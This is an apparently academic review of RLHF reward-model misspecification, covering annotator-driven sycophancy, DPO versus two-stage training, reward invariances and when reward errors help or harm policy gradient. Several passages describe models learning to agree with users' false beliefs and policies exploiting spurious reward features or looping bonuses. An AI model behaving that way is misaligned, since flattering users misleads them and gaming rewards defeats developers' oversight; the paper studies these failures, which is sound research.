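A language model is sycophantic when it agrees with a user's false belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, ask whether annotators' own bias is enough to cause this. Their main analysis assumes an unrestricted reward function and unlimited comparisons, and first takes the Bradley-Terry model to be correct. For a prompt $x$ that expresses a false belief, they compare responses $y_1$ that agree with the user and responses $y_0$ that correct the user. The average learned reward is higher for agreement exactly when

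$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)}{P(y_0\succ y_1\mid x)}\right] > 0$$

where the average is over responses from the reference policy. A majority for agreement isn't enough. If agreeing responses win 60% of the votes against nine-tenths of the corrections but only 1% against the rest, $B$ is about −0.09 and the reward slightly favors correction. When $B$ is positive, though, a larger reward model or more data from the same annotators only reproduces their bias more exactly.

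Shapira and colleagues then looked for the bias in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions and had the user either suggest a wrong answer or challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 128 responses, telling the language model to agree with the user in half of them and correct the user in the other half. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. As $N$ grew, best-of-$N$ sampling chose sycophantic responses more often on those prompts and less often on the others.

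Those percentages apply to prompts built around a false belief, not to ordinary use. The reward models were also finite networks, so poor fit could explain part of the result. But Sharma and co-authors found in 2024 that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities, so at least part of the bias comes from people's judgments.

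### Known costs and unknown values

Integrated training comes from problems where the objective is known. The retailer in the previous section knows what unsold units and unmet demand cost, so it can measure how good an order was even if its model of demand is bad.

Developers of reward models have the opposite problem, because they can sample as many responses as they like but don't know how good any of them is. Theorists can avoid this by assuming a true reward. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, evaluates a learned reward by inducing a policy from it and measuring that policy's true reward. Developers come closest to the retailer's position on tasks where a unit test or a proof checker can verify the answer. On other tasks, they have to score the induced policy with further human judgments or a second model.

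Call the measured score $m(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + e(x,y)$, where $e$ is the error that remains after averaging over many judgments. Integrated training then chooses the policy $\hat\pi$ that has the highest measured value among the policies that the reward class can induce. If $\pi^\circ$ is the one with the highest true value, then

$$V^*(\pi^\circ) - V^*(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^\circ}[e]$$

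This follows because $\hat\pi$ has at least as high a measured value as $\pi^\circ$, and a policy's measured value differs from its true value only by its average error. Overrating all outputs equally does no harm, but a judge who overrates the outputs of $\hat\pi$ more than those of $\pi^\circ$ can make integrated training choose the wrong policy. For the retailer, $e$ is zero.

Using a second model as the judge doesn't remove $e$, because the judge is also a reward model and so, by the argument's first premise, is misspecified too. In experiments by Raychev and colleagues, the 32-billion-parameter judge agreed with 79% of the vote-based labels on held-out pairs of human stories. But it rated one setting highly in which 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line. The 32-billion-parameter judge also favored one of the two kinds of smaller judge, but when a different, larger judge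 compared the best policies from each kind, the larger judge preferred the favored kind in only 42 of 80 comparisons.

### Which errors integrated training can correct

If the measured score is accurate, integrated training corrects errors from an inadequate reward class as far as the class allows, though it can't add a missing feature.

Raychev and colleagues compared judges by the policies they produced, though they didn't use integrated training. They trained policies with seven versions of one reasoning judge, saved at different points in its training. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. Judges that reasoned first were also more accurate at every size than judges that didn't, but produced policies with lower peak ratings in seven of eight matched settings. The average difference, taken over each policy's five best ratings, was 107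 points. Choosing judges by behavior could therefore improve policies almost as much as doubling the judges' size. However, the margins of error excluded zero in only five of the eight settings, and the two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained. The result also assumes that the 32-billion-parameter judge is correct.

When the model of human choice is wrong, what integrated training can correct depends on which assumption fails. A mistake about how noisy annotators are is easy to correct. In one robustness test in *MAVRL* (2026), a method that learns rewards from several types of feedback, simulated annotators choose almost at random, while the reward model assumes that they are almost always right. With that test's settings, a response that is better by one point wins 50.2% of the time, but the model predicts 99.3%. Maximum likelihood with unlimited data would fit these choices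 by making every reward 500 times too small. Best-of-N sampling would still choose the same responses, but a policy trained with a fixed KL penalty would hardly move from the reference policy. Integrated training would restore the scale, as would a smaller penalty.

Errors from pooling annotators' preferences are harder to correct. In the example with two groups of annotators, integrated training again chooses A if it scores policies by majority vote, because A wins 62% of the votes. It chooses B only if annotators also report how strongly they feel, on a scale that means the same thing to everyone. So the correction comes from a different kind of feedback, which a developer could also use to fit the reward model in the ordinary way.

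Intransitive preferences may leave integrated training without a definite target for correcting the reward model. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 60% of the votes. If each pair is compared equally often, maximum likelihood gives all three the same reward. Integrated training can break the tie by scoring each policy against a fixed opponent, but the winner depends on the opponent, since A does best against B and B does best against C. No reward function represents these preferences, so regret isn't defined until the developer decides what the true reward should be.

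Integrated training can't correct flawed judgments if it uses the same judgments to score behavior, because the bias is then part of the target. Shapira and colleagues derive a correction for sycophancy that subtracts a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a false belief. But this correction requires knowing which beliefs are false and detecting agreement reliably, and comparisons from biased annotators don't provide that information.

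### How better optimization can make flawed judgments worse

The decomposition in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* explains how a bias that hardly matters in the data can come to dominate behavior. The paper writes the learned reward as

$$r(x,y) = \alpha\, q(x,y) + (1-\alpha)\, s(x,y)$$

where $q$ is the probability that the response is really acceptable, $s$ is a spurious feature that annotators happened to reward, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the true part. Under the KL-regularized solution, two responses $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt have relative probability

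$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}\exp\left(\frac{\alpha\,\Delta q + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta s}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\Delta q$ and $\Delta s$ are the first response's leads over the second. A response with a lower $q$ can therefore gain probability if its spurious lead is large enough, and a smaller $\beta$ magnifies the effect.

The paper's worked example has three possible responses. The reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their spurious scores are 0.2, 0.3 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst response has the highest reward. It is so rare under the reference policy that reward and acceptability still have a correlation of 0.88. The formula gives these results as the penalty weakens:

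| Penalty $\beta$ | Average reward | Average acceptability | Share of the worst response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0.55 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 23% |
| 0.005 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 69% |
| Approaching 0 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 100% |

Optimization helps at first, because it mostly moves probability from the second response to the first. Below a $\beta$ of about 0.008, the policy is worse than it was before optimization, even though its reward keeps rising as $\beta$ falls.

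Integrated training can have an effect similar to that of the stronger optimizer in the table, even when the optimizer is unchanged. Suppose the rewards in the example are annotators' carefully averaged scores, and that the third response rarely appeared in two-stage training, so the resulting reward model scores it at 0.5. An optimizer that always picks the highest score then returns the first response, which has an acceptability of 0.9. Annotators would give the third response 0.64 and the first 0.62, so integrated training adjusts the reward model until the optimizer returns the third. This raises the judged score by 0.02 but lowers acceptability by 0.5, close to the maximum loss of 0.52 that the bound in the previous part allows here.

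In this case, the two-stage reward model did better because its error offset the annotators' bias. But likelihood training could just as well overrate a response that annotators would reject on sight, and then integrated training would remove the error and improve the policy. Which happens more often is an empirical question that neither the decomposition nor the evidence on sycophancy settles.

### Whether better judgments are available

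Defenders of integrated training can reply that it needn't use the original judgments. Annotators could judge what the trained policy does, and take more time or get assistance. If their new judgments are better than the original comparisons, integrated training can correct some of the errors in those comparisons.

Looking at the trained policy's responses does make a rare flaw easier to find. In the last example, an annotator would have to read about 50 responses from the reference policy to see the worst one once. At $\beta = 0.005$, it makes up about seven of every ten responses from the trained policy. But seeing it helps only if the annotator recognizes what is wrong with it, and a policy trained on people's judgments produces the responses that those judgments overrate.

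There is less evidence that more time, assistance or different annotators would improve the judgments enough. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias toward agreement may be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, since that person may share the false belief. Independent annotators would then be less biased, but Shapira and colleagues didn't test this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that shared working conditions may bias many annotators in the same direction. Agreement between annotators would then be a poor test of whether new judgments are better.

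Assistance can also fail. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* cites a 2023 study by Nikhil Agarwal and co-authors, who gave radiologists an AI system's probability assessments. The radiologists knew the assessments were well calibrated, yet many overrode confident predictions with less accurate judgments of their own. The combination did so poorly that the researchers recommended leaving many cases to either the radiologist or the AI alone. Diagnosis differs from comparing a chatbot's responses, but the study is a reason to measure whether assistance improves judgments before training on them.

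Even if new judgments are better, two-stage training can use them too. A developer could collect careful comparisons of the trained policy's responses, add them to the data and refit the reward model by likelihood. In the model that Aouad and colleagues analyze, a fixed set of comparisons limits the true reward that any method can achieve, so integrated training can't exceed that limit without new judgments. Their model assumes that rewards of different responses are independent, which rules out learning about one response from another, so real limits are probably looser. A fair test would still have to give both methods the same new judgments. Otherwise, an improvement that came from the data would look like a benefit of integrated training.

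## Theory comparing a separate reward model with fitting the policy directly

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference comparisons in one stage instead of two, without a separate reward model. It differs from integrated training because it still chooses its parameters by how well they predict the comparisons, so results about DPO are only indirect evidence on integrated training. They show that combining the stages doesn't by itself protect against misspecification, and that training with a separate reward model can require far less data.

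### How the policy stands in for the reward

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, which multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and divides by a factor $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. Call this policy $\pi_r$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

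$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Calculating $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response. But $Z(x)$ is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so it cancels. Developers can therefore replace the reward model in the usual loss with $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, the policy's implicit reward:

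$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i}) - \hat r_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

Minimizing this loss raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, and the effect is strongest for the pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. Training doesn't require sampling from the language model. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO at sentiment control, summarization and single-turn dialogue.

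Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, the substitution doesn't restrict which reward functions can be represented, because every reward function equals the implicit reward of some policy plus a term that depends only on the prompt. However, a network of fixed size can't represent every policy, so in practice its implicit rewards are a restricted class too.

DPO fits the policy's parameters by maximum likelihood, just as two-stage training fits the reward model's. Integrated training would instead choose $\theta$ to maximize the true value $V^*(\pi_\theta)$. Comparing DPO with two-stage training therefore tests whether removing a stage helps, but not whether parameters should be chosen based on how the resulting policy behaves.

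### Which method wins when a class is misspecified

Shi and colleagues compare the two methods, assuming unlimited preference data and perfect optimization. They also consider online DPO, which keeps collecting preference comparisons between responses from the current policy. The result depends on whether the reward class contains the true reward and whether the policy class contains the best policy.

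| Reward class | Policy class | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Two-stage training and DPO both find the best policy |
| Correct | Misspecified | Two-stage training finds the best policy in the class; DPO can do worse, even online |
| Misspecified | Correct | DPO finds the best policy; two-stage training can do worse |
| Misspecified | Misspecified, equivalent to the reward class | Two-stage training and DPO tie; online DPO can beat both |
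| Misspecified | Misspecified, larger or smaller than the reward class | Either can win |

Their main example has three responses, which the reference policy produces equally often. The first two are equally good and the third is worse. A restricted class must score the third response exactly halfway between the other two, which rules out the true reward. If the good responses have a reward of 1, the bad one 0, and $\beta = 0.1$, the policies have these KL-penalized true values:

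| Restricted class | Two-stage | DPO | Integrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Policy only | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Reward model only | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Both | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

A restricted class of reward models can't score both good responses above the bad one. Maximum likelihood training scores all three equally, so the policy stays at the reference, whose value is 0.67. Integrated training can score the two good responses 1 and −1 and the bad one 0. This ranks the second good response below the bad one, but the policy then returns the first good response almost every time.

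When only the reward model is restricted, DPO does better because it has a richer class, and a developer could get the same benefit from a larger reward model. When only the policy is restricted, two-stage training does better because its second stage, which DPO lacks, searches for the policy with the highest reward in the class. When both classes are restricted in the same way, the two methods fit the same rewards to the same data and end up with the same policy. This last case is the fairest test of joining the stages, but the tie doesn't count against integrated training, which would still gain 0.22 here.

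The last row of the theorem is weaker than it looks, since it shows only that two-stage training does better in some examples and DPO does better in others. In one example where two-stage training does better, with a value of 0.73 against 0.67, the reward class contains a single reward, so there is nothing to learn. In one where DPO does better, the values differ by less than 0.00001.

### How close online DPO comes to integrated training

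Collecting fresh comparisons during training can greatly improve DPO's results. In another of Shi and colleagues' examples, the three responses have true rewards of 24, 12 and 0, $\beta$ is 1, and both classes have the halfway restriction and a cap on how far the policy can move. Ordinary DPO reaches a value of about 15.6, while online DPO reaches about 20.3, the best the class allows. The comparison between the second and third responses moves the restricted policy in the wrong direction, but as the policy improves, it rarely produces the second response, so that pair drops out of the data. But if the first two responses both have a reward of 12, online DPO stays at the reference policy's value of 8.0, below the best available value of 9.9.

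The gain in the first case comes from the new comparisons, which would help two-stage training with an equivalent reward class just as much.

Shi and colleagues also prove that online DPO can approximate integrated training. It has to sample pairs from the current policy and give extra weight to those where the model is nearly certain which response people prefer, because likelihood barely registers errors there. The direction in which the loss pushes the parameters then matches that of the true value, except that each pair's weight has a relative error of at most

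$$|\varepsilon| \le \frac{d}{6\sqrt3\;\sigma'(R+d)}$$

where $R$ is the range of the true rewards, $d$ the largest error in an implicit reward difference, and $\sigma'$ the slope of $\sigma$. If $R = 1$ and $d = 0.1$, the weights are right to within about 5%. If $R = 5$ and $d = 5$, the bound is over 10,000 and guarantees nothing. So the guarantee is strong when the model is nearly right and disappears when it is badly misspecified, which is when integrated training has the most to offer.

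### Why a separate reward model can need less data

With limited data, a separate reward model can have an advantage even if both classes are correct. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which a language model writes two tokens (words or pieces of words), $y$ and then $\omega$. The true reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of its $d$ features. A reward model sees the finished response, so it can learn that simple rule. The policy must choose the first token before the second exists, so its preference among first tokens also has to reflect what is likely to follow:

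$$\text{Reward model:}\;\; r_{\text{sparse}}^\top\psi(y) \qquad \text{Policy:}\;\; r_{\text{sparse}}^\top\psi(y) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid y)}\exp\big(\psi_1(y,\omega)\big)$$

Here $\psi$ lists the features, $r_{\text{sparse}}$ is a vector with $k$ nonzero weights, and $\psi_1$ is the one feature that determines the second token's reward. The extra term depends on the reference policy and can involve all $d$ features, which makes the policy harder to learn than the reward.

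With $n$ comparisons, the reward model's squared error is at most of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, while the policy's is at least of order $d/n$. Suppose $k = 10$ of $d = 10{,}000$ features matter. Ignoring constants, about 92 comparisons are enough to bring the reward model's error down to 1, while the policy needs at least 10,000. The reward model's advantage is guaranteed only up to about 1.1 million comparisons in this example, because $d/n$ shrinks faster and then falls below the reward model's bound.

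The advantage also depends on using an estimator that looks for sparse rewards. With plain maximum likelihood, both errors have an upper bound of order $d/n$. Shi and colleagues chose the reference policy to make the extra term complicated and assumed the weights for the second token are known. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) build on this theory in *DDO-RM* but caution that the theory's strongest separations come from stylized constructions.

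Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using a public model of harmlessness as the true reward. They weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer, and the policy by freezing its first half. When only one of the two was weakened, the results matched the theory. When both were weakened, two-stage training and online DPO still differed, which the researchers attribute to the reward model being too weak. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, the reward model learned preferences better than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce. The experiments used small models and three random seeds, and the "correct" reward model was the true reward itself, so two-stage training had no estimation error in that case.

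### How DPO can reverse a preference

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, describe DPO's errors geometrically. The true reward is a point in a space with one dimension for every prompt and response. The policy class can express only a thin surface of implicit rewards in that space. With unlimited data, DPO picks the point on the surface that is closest to the truth in this sense:

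$$\hat r_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \arg\min_{r}\sum_{x,y,y'} n(x,y,y')\;\mathrm{KL}\big(P^*(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\|\,P_r(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)$$

where $n(x,y,y')$ is how often the data compare the two responses, $P^*$ is the true preference probability and $P_r$ the one that $r$ predicts. If the truth lies on the surface, the counts don't matter. If it doesn't, they decide where DPO lands.

In their example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter and produces the responses in proportion to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, starting from $\theta = 0$. It can raise the first response only by lowering the second. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO learns that the first is better and raises $\theta$, which makes the best response rarer. With $\beta = 1$, the average true rewards are:

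| Method | $\theta$ | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 2.00 |
| DPO, only the first and third responses compared | 1 | 1.85 |
| DPO, all pairs compared equally often | −0.43 | 2.17 |
| Two-stage training with a correct reward model | −0.99 | 2.42 |

In the second row, the best response falls from 33% of outputs to 9%, even though the comparisons are unlimited and free of errors. The reversal begins once comparisons between the first and third responses make up about 65% of the total, if the other two pairs are equally common.

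The example gives a valid reason for caution about DPO, but it doesn't show that two-stage training is safe. Fitting a separate reward model by likelihood also selects the closest point in its own class, with the same weights. Two-stage training does better in the table because its reward class contains the true reward. With a reward class as narrow as the policy's, it would make the same mistake.

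### The AuxDPO remedy

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the data. Training can adjust the offsets to fit the comparisons, but a constraint keeps them from changing the policy that RLHF would choose, at least for small moves from the reference. In the example, adding the same amount to the first two rewards makes no difference to first order, because the policy can only shift probability between those two responses. AuxDPO can therefore split the true rewards of 2, 3 and 1 into offsets of 2.5, 2.5 and 1, which don't affect the policy, and implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0, which do.

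As long as the data cover all the pairs, in any proportions, AuxDPO gives $\theta = -0.5$ and an average reward of 2.20. This is below 2.42 because the theory is accurate only when $\beta$ is large and the policy changes little. Although AuxDPO maximizes likelihood, it is closer to integrated training than DPO is, because it uses knowledge of the optimizer to determine which errors can be kept out of the policy.

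Gopalan and colleagues compared AuxDPO with DPO and two of its variants on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, the 8-billion-parameter model answered 25.4% correctly before training. After training on general preference data, it answered 27.1% correctly with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on MMLU-Pro questions, it answered 46.6% correctly with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO also clearly beat DPO when the researchers trained only the last block of a model, as one would expect if misspecification were the problem.

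These gains support the theory less than they support the method. A large model has far more parameters than the data have responses, so usually only all-zero offsets satisfy the constraint exactly. The researchers instead use a soft penalty and keep the offsets from vanishing, and the extra flexibility may help for a reason other than the one the theory gives. The experiments also didn't include two-stage training, so they don't show whether AuxDPO makes up for the missing reward model.

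### Training on fresh ratings without a reward model

DPO still assumes a model of preferences and uses a fixed set of comparisons. The nearest counterpart of sample average approximation, the model-free method from operations research, is to have people rate the policy's own responses and train on the ratings. It relies on the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r^*(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r^*(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

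A developer samples responses, uses people's ratings in place of $r^*$, and makes highly rated responses more likely. If the ratings are right on average, the direction of the update is too. This method uses no reward class, so there is none to misspecify. The policy class and the raters' judgment still limit the result.

Researchers have also developed methods that need only comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) analyzes a model-free algorithm of this kind. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) instead uses a zeroth-order method, which changes the parameters slightly, measures whether the outcome improves, and estimates the gradient from the difference.

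The drawback is that this requires many labels. Each rating covers only one response, which the policy may rarely produce after the next few updates. A run of 1,000 updates with 256 rated responses each would take 256,000 ratings, and a developer who wanted to try a different $\beta$ would have to collect many new ones. A trained reward model can score any number of new responses. Measuring the effect of small parameter changes also takes many labels. If a change raises the policy's win rate from 50% to 51%, it takes about 2,500 comparisons to make the standard error as small as the improvement. Those comparisons test only one direction of change, and there are as many independent directions as the policy has parameters.

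A developer could also combine fresh ratings with a reward model, using the reward model for most of the signal and the ratings to correct it:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r^*] = \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r_\phi] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[(r^*-r_\phi)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]$$

The first term needs no new labels. The second needs ratings, but only to estimate the reward model's error. If the reward model explains 90% of the variation in ratings, roughly a tenth as many labels give the same precision. Misspecification then means that training requires more labels, not that the policy is steered wrong. The saving shrinks if optimization moves the policy toward responses that the reward model scores inaccurately.

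## Reward errors that leave behavior unchanged

Some errors in a reward model don't change what the optimizer returns, and others change the result without lowering its true reward. If most misspecification is of these kinds, it gives developers little reason to train reward models for the behavior they lead to. But which errors are harmless depends on the optimizer and on how long it runs.

### Changes that preserve the policy exactly

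Suppose a reward model adds an amount $c(x)$ to its score for every response to a prompt $x$. The KL-penalized policy then doesn't change, because the extra factor cancels:

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)+c(x))/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y')+c(x))/\beta}} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

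A reward model could score every answer to medical questions 100 points too high and still induce the right policy. Best-of-N sampling would also return the same response as it would without the error.

Potential-based shaping is the equivalent for an agent that earns a reward at every step. It adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards and $\Phi$ can be any function of the state that is zero where an episode ends. Over $T$ steps the additions telescope:

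$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The first term on the right is zero at the end of the episode, so every path from the same start gains or loses the same amount. For a language model the start is the prompt, so shaping adds another constant per prompt. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs to bonuses that don't have this form. For example, an agent that gets a bonus for each step toward a goal can collect it forever by walking back and forth, whereas under shaping the step back loses what the step forward gained. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change other than shaping and positive linear transformations can make a suboptimal policy look best.

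As in the earlier case of nearly random annotators, multiplying all rewards by a positive number $k$ doesn't affect a policy that only maximizes reward, but it does change a KL-penalized policy. Replacing $\exp(r/\beta)$ with $\exp(kr/\beta)$ is the same as dividing $\beta$ by $k$. Take two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, with true rewards of 1 and 0 and $\beta = 0.5$. The best policy returns the better response 88% of the time. Doubling the rewards raises this to 98% and halving them lowers it to 73%, and either error lowers KL-penalized value by about 0.04. If annotators are noisier only on hard prompts, likelihood training shrinks the rewards on just those prompts, and no single $\beta$ corrects that.

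| Change to the reward | Bradley-Terry loss | Full maximizer | Best-of-N | KL-penalized policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant per prompt, or shaping | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Positive rescaling | Changes | Same | Same | Changes |
| Any other change that keeps the ranking | Changes | Same | Same | Changes |
| Any other change that keeps the top response | Changes | Same | Can change | Changes |

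*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves general versions of these results for sequential problems. It compares the changes to the reward that leave a source of data the same with the changes that don't affect an application. The data are good enough if every change that leaves them the same also doesn't affect the application. The set of optimal policies stays the same under any change that keeps the same actions optimal. Far fewer changes preserve policies with an entropy penalty, which is closely related to the KL penalty. Shaping the reward, or moving it between possible next states without changing its average, leaves these policies unchanged, but rescaling it can change them.

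Noisy comparisons reveal more about rewards than perfect ones, because how often people disagree shows how far apart two rewards are, while perfect comparisons show only their order. This requires the noise to have exactly the assumed form, and Skalse and colleagues note that such assumptions are unlikely to hold perfectly.

For a KL-penalized policy, then, exact invariance gives the objection almost nothing. Two rewards induce the same policy only if they differ by a constant per prompt, and the Bradley-Terry loss ignores that difference anyway. Any other error has a cost. If $\pi^*$ is the policy that the true reward induces and $\pi$ the one that the reward model induces, the regret on a prompt is

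$$V^*(\pi^*) - V^*(\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

which is zero only if the two policies are the same. The objection has to be that most errors cost very little, not that they cost nothing.

An error can also be harmless in one environment and harmful in another. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a reward network for a small grid in which an agent walks to a goal block. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the block and 0 otherwise, but the network learned to return 0 whenever a goal block was visible and 1 when none was. In a second grid with two goals, one block stays visible when the agent covers the other, so the network's outputs were badly wrong, at about 0 on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere. Policies trained on the network still did almost exactly as well as policies trained on the true reward. But Michaud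 and colleagues point out that if the grid contained an object that deleted all the goals, the agent would head for that object and get no true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that rewards that are equivalent in one environment can differ arbitrarily wherever the dynamics of another environment differ.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

An optimizer that stops early adds further possibilities. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policy gradient, the family of algorithms that includes PPO. Their theory covers one prompt, a finite set of outputs, exact gradients and no KL penalty. Each output has a logit, a number whose exponential sets the output's relative probability. When outputs share no features, the logit of $y$ changes at the rate

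$$\pi_t(y)\,\big(r_\phi(y) - \bar r_t\big)$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy at time $t$ and $\bar r_t$ its average score under the reward model. An output therefore gains quickly only if it scores above average and the policy already produces it often. Shang and colleagues derive five kinds of error from this:

| Error in the reward model | Effect |
|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy can move to the bad output |
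| A common bad output gets a middling score | Harmful: the policy can stall on it |
| An output gets a wrong score that is still below the initial average | Usually benign, unless it is the best output |
| An output that the initial policy rarely produces gets a wrong score | Benign |
| A common, mediocre output gets a low score | Beneficial: the policy reaches the best output sooner |

Surprisingly, a reward error can help training. In one of their simulations, the best output has a true reward of 1 and an initial probability of 5%, a mediocre output has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and three bad outputs have rewards of −1 and share the remaining 45%. The average reward starts at 0. Under the true reward, the mediocre output's logit initially grows at a rate of $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ and the best output's at $0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$, so the best output at first becomes rarer.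 If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre output at −1, the average falls to −0.9. The best output's logit then grows at 0.095, and the mediocre output's shrinks. In the simulations, the policy trained on the true reward concentrated on the mediocre output and stalled there, while the policy trained on the wrong reward moved directly to the best output.

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. If $p$ is the best output's initial probability, training takes time of order at least $p^{-14/13}$ on the true reward and at most $p^{-1}$ on the wrong one. Ignoring constants, the guaranteed ratio between these times is only about 3 when $p$ is one in a million. The result also depends on the outputs' features. If the mediocre output resembles the best one, learning to produce it can help, and giving it a low score can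 then do harm.

The same effect appeared in a language model. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts that each had two formatting constraints. One version of the reward gave half credit for each constraint met, and the other gave credit only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one. In that setting, the all-or-nothing reward taught the model both constraints in only about half of the runs, and in the others the model learned neither.

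Beneficial errors do little to support the objection. The first section's claim that no reward induces a better policy than the true one depends on the optimizer finding the best policy. If training stops early, a deliberately wrong reward can induce a better policy than the true reward does, and integrated training could find such a reward. Integrated training can therefore help a slow optimizer even without misspecification.

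### Accuracy that ignores harmless errors

If harmless errors are common, leaving them out should make a reward model's accuracy a better guide to the policy it produces. Standard accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response $y^+$ scores higher than the rejected response $y^-$. Shang and colleagues' harm-aware accuracy counts a comparison as correct if

$$r_\phi(x,y^-) < \max\big\{r_\phi(x,y^+),\ \bar r(x)\big\}$$

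where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the initial policy's own responses. It forgives a wrong ranking when the rejected response scores too low to attract the policy.

The experiment trained each of four language models three times with each of 13 reward models, and used another reward model as the true reward. The rank correlations below, between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward, are calculated from the published results for the individual reward models. The last two columns give the share of the largest gain that a developer would lose by picking the most accurate reward model.

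| Language model | Correlation, standard | Correlation, harm-aware | Gain lost, standard | Gain lost, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | just under 0.40 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy clearly helps with the two Llama models, hardly with OLMo and not at all with Qwen, where the exemption almost never applied. With only 13 reward models, chance often produces correlations of 0.3 in either direction, so even the improvements are uncertain. Both measures can also miss large differences in training results. For example, internlm2-1_8b-reward had a harm-aware accuracy of about 85% for both Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo. Training with it improved OLMo more than any other reward model did, but the trained Llama model's responses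 won fewer than 1% of comparisons with those of the untrained model.

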